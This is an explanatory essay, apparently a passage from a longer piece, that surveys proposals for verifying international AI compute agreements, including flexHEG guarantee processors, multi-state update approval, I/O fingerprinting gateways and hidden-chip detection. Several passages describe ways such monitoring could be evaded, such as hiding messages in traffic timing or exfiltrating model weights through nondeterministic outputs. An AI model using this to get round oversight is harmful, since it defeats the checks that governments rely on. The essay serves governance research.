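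No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could check compliance with one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the job into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a state's chips did the work it declared and that this work follows the rules. They must also confirm that the state is not doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

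### Why backdoors matter more here

Most buyers of accelerators have little reason to worry that the designer has planted a backdoor, because the designer wants to keep their business. But under an arms-control agreement, the designer may answer to a government that would gain a great deal by cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the attackers are well-resourced states. Baker and colleagues point out that research on hardware security often treats the factory as dishonest but trusts the designer, and under such an agreement both may be untrustworthy.

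If China relied on signed reports from Nvidia chips in American data centres, Washington could order Nvidia to sign firmware that left a forbidden training run out of the reports. China would also worry that Nvidia chips in its own data centres might spy on it or stop working in a crisis. It could avoid that risk by using Huawei's accelerators, but the United States would then have to trust Huawei's reports.

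Proposals for checking AI models within one country usually rely on some trust in the chipmaker. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential safety audits, calls trust in AMD's or Intel's closed microcode and security firmware "unavoidable". It argues that this code is the same for every user, so the operator of a data centre can't use it to target a particular victim. That argument holds against a dishonest operator, but not against a government that can give AMD orders. The paper also assumes that processors report their firmware version correctly, and Shen and Qin showed that AMD's Milan processors can be made to report a false one.

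### What the two sides would have to establish

Baker and colleagues describe what it would take to rely on a chip whose designer is a suspect, starting with the keys. Anyone who kept copies of the keys that Nvidia burns into its GPUs could sign false reports for those chips. A chip could instead generate its own key, so that nobody else ever held it. Both sides would then have to trust the chip's random number generator, the kind of circuit that Becker and colleagues weakened by changing a few dopants.

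The designer would also have to prove that the design contains no planted weaknesses, by disclosing it to experts from the other side. They would attack it, test it and try to prove mathematically that its security functions work. Companies would resist, although Baker and colleagues note that much of the leading AI chip designs has reportedly been stolen already, which may limit the further harm from disclosure. A planted weakness can also look like an ordinary design choice. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides design the critical parts together and justify every choice to each other.

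Next, the inspectors need proof that the finished chips match the design. They could image a random sample, but this is very slow for chips as large as an H100. Baker and colleagues think money could solve this. Inspectors could examine each layer on a different copy of the chip and use many electron beams at once, as some machines in chip factories already do. They could also image only the part that handles security, provided they confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it and that it isn't a decoy.

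Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in a thousand. If a cheater had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls below 10% if only 100 were altered. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a secret training run, which needs many altered chips, than at detecting the smuggling of a finished model out of the monitored system, which may need only one.

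Even a flawless chip can run unapproved firmware. Ordinary attestation checks a chip at one moment, so an owner could load the approved firmware for the check and replace it afterwards. To prevent this, designers could add an irreversible counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. Inspectors could also send queries at random times and demand a fast answer, though this would not work on an isolated network. The reference measurement can't come from the suspected designer, so Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides produce it together by simulating a correct start-up.

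Finally, the designer has to lose the power to sign updates. Many systems can already revoke a signing key, and the inspecting state could then approve firmware instead. But this would give that state power over its rival's chips, so the rival would want a part in approving updates.

### A second processor beside the accelerator

The best-developed proposal for sharing that power is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, a co-author, had the original idea. Engineers would put a small open-source chip, called a guarantee processor, beside the accelerator and seal both in a protective enclosure, rather than try to make the huge, secret accelerator itself trustworthy.

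In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can record it, encrypt it or hold it back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how thousands of these processors could together enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Each processor counts the operations on its own accelerator and attaches a log to every result it sends. The log has a separate entry for each accelerator that contributed, because a single running total would count some work twice.

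Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With one running total, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. If each accelerator had a separate entry, the log would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes they normally exchange.

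A developer might try to get around the limit by stopping just below it, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a new run. The guarantee processors could refuse outside data unless someone had registered its hash three months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would then take at least 30 months.

The enclosure protects all this from physical tampering. A simple one would show inspectors that somebody had opened it. A stronger one would erase the secret keys when it detected tampering, and might also destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely.

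### Whose consent an update would need

AI changes quickly, so the rules would have to change too. In the simplest arrangement, the owner chooses when to install an update, and the guarantee processor only reports which rules it applies and whether the accelerator has followed them. In the stricter arrangement, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden work, and the owner can't avoid new rules by ignoring them.

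For the stricter version, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, to sign each update. Each update would expire after, say, three months, and the accelerator would then lock until the owner installed a new one. An operator could bring the update in on a disk, so the chips would not need an internet connection.

But if every approver has to sign, any one of them could shut down all the chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers extend the current rules. If an extension needed only one signature, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If it needed two out of three, two blocs could join forces to demand concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest several partial remedies, including signing devices that cannot approve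 two conflicting versions of the rules, but say that these devices need more research.

The states could also decide by a large majority. The minority might then face a rule that happened to slow down the type of chip it mainly used, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. If they get one, the rules can never be stricter than the most risk-tolerant state with a veto will accept.

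### The control that owners fear

A treaty based on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) could give foreign governments a kill switch over accelerators, which would lock every three months unless those governments signed an authorisation. The mechanism would be public and shared by several states, but a data centre in Beijing would still depend on Washington's signature. China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of hiding this kind of power in its H20 chip.

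Petrie and colleagues concede that such a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that states could use flexHEGs only to verify, which would give nobody a new way to switch off a chip. An owner could refuse to provide a report, and the other side would draw its own conclusions. If states chose to have the chips enforce rules, requiring several signatures would make it hard for one government to abuse them, and the chips could always allow small computations. They also argue that governments will only consider such a scheme if they come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that they would then impose some form of control anyway, probably a more intrusive one.

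The reply is convincing for verification but much less so for enforced rules, because the people who approve updates now can't guarantee what later approvers will sign. Dalrymple's original plan would have permanently limited what updates could do, for instance so that they could never make a chip report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define "kill switch" and "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them, and put the definitions in firmware that nobody could ever correct. Petrie and colleagues conclude that leaving out forced updates is probably the best way to keep to the spirit of the plan.

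An agreement that relies on verification alone may also be more stable than one enforced by locks on the chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that caught its rival cheating could respond at once if its own chips had no locks. With locks, it would first have to find a way to remove them. In the worst case, one state would discover how to break the locks and then use its veto to keep every other state's chips locked.

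None of this removes the fear of a hidden backdoor in the guarantee processor itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the accelerator if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then falsify a result alone, but either could stop the accelerator by making its own processor give a different output. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this risk of sabotage. Three processors with a majority vote would reduce it, but the two blocs would have to agree on who made the third.

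### Checking without trusting the accelerator

Another approach is to assume the accelerator can't be trusted and check its work elsewhere. During training, a developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of training at random, repeat the calculations on other machines and compare the results. About 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a state that had misreported one record in a thousand.

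The developer's state won't send its models to a foreign laboratory, so the checks would take place in a jointly trusted data centre. Baker and colleagues describe one in which the inspecting state supplies and guards the computers, while the inspected state controls the room around them. The inspected state would block radio signals, search people on the way out and limit the information that leaves to something like "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be hard to achieve.

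If inspectors rerun a computation on the same model of accelerator, a backdoor in the chip could reproduce the same false result. They could convert the program to run on chips from their own suppliers, but different chips round numbers differently, so the results would only match approximately. Simulating the suspect accelerator in software would be more exact, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs around 10,000 times as much as running the chip, so inspectors could only use it on tiny samples.

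Simpler chips are easier to trust because there is less to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest that FPGAs could do some of the checking, since their regular structure makes irregularities easier to spot. An owner can also arrange the same function on an FPGA in many different ways, so a factory would struggle to know where to put a Trojan. Older manufacturing processes should help too, because their larger features are easier to image. But such chips are slow. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell accelerator, which would be enough to recheck a small part of the work.

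Sensors outside the chip avoid even more of the problem. A power meter can show that an accelerator used more electricity than its declared work required. Such measurements are imprecise, so Baker and colleagues recommend them only where a small amount of undeclared work would do little harm.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A gateway hashes all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state, which can later demand the data behind any hash for a check in a secure facility. An optical splitter, which only divides a beam of light, gives a copy of the outgoing signal to the inspected state, which can use it to confirm that only hashes are leaving.

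The data centre could still try to hide messages in the timing or technical labels of its traffic. The gateway therefore sends data on a fixed schedule and overwrites the labels with random numbers. Both states contribute to each random number, and each has to commit to its part before seeing the other's. Only one side has to trust any given processor in the gateway, because the other side can watch what it does.

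The greatest advantage of this design may be that it doesn't require proving that a chip is clean. In a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, Ilhan and colleagues found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. Repeating a model's calculations doesn't always give the same text, so a cheat could hide about a tenth of a bit per token in the small differences. With 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would shrink this channel.

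Outside checks also help the inspecting state much more than the chips' owner. The gateway does not restrict incoming hidden messages, so a Chinese data centre with American accelerators could still receive a trigger that shuts them down.

All these methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first part to fail as dangerous AI came to need less computing power. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but had located the buildings for only 15%, partly because it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site of about that size could complete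 a run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly ten months.

### What it would cost, and what exists

The estimates below cover quite different things. Some are calendar time, and others are years of work that a team could share.

| Part | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the gateway | A small team for a few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Sensors for chip activity | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
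| Complete flexHEG | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Enclosure that shows tampering | 2–10 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Open design for a guarantee processor | 10–40 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
| System for recording and checking an accelerator's work | About 24 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEGs built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI | Petrie and Aarne |

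Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in their figures, which assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million if an outside group leads it. Replacing accelerators whose security turns out to be inadequate would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, about the number of Nvidia data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023 alone, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

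Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's accelerators have secure boot and attestation, and OpenTitan and Caliptra offer open designs that a guarantee processor could build on. A flexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors in enclosures with the highest US government security rating, but nobody has shown that such an enclosure can cope with the heat of an AI accelerator. Britain's AI Security Institute has also worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that used confidential computing to test a model without exposing it.

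In research published by mid-2026, the harder parts were still proposals. Cankaya and colleagues had tested their gateway only in a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second. A single data-centre link typically carries 100 gigabits a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the field "unevenly mature in practice". Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

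Human inspections could start much sooner than checks built into chips. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include human inspectors, while only four include built-in checks. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. An agreement signed in the next few years would probably have to rely mainly on such inspections, along with whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.
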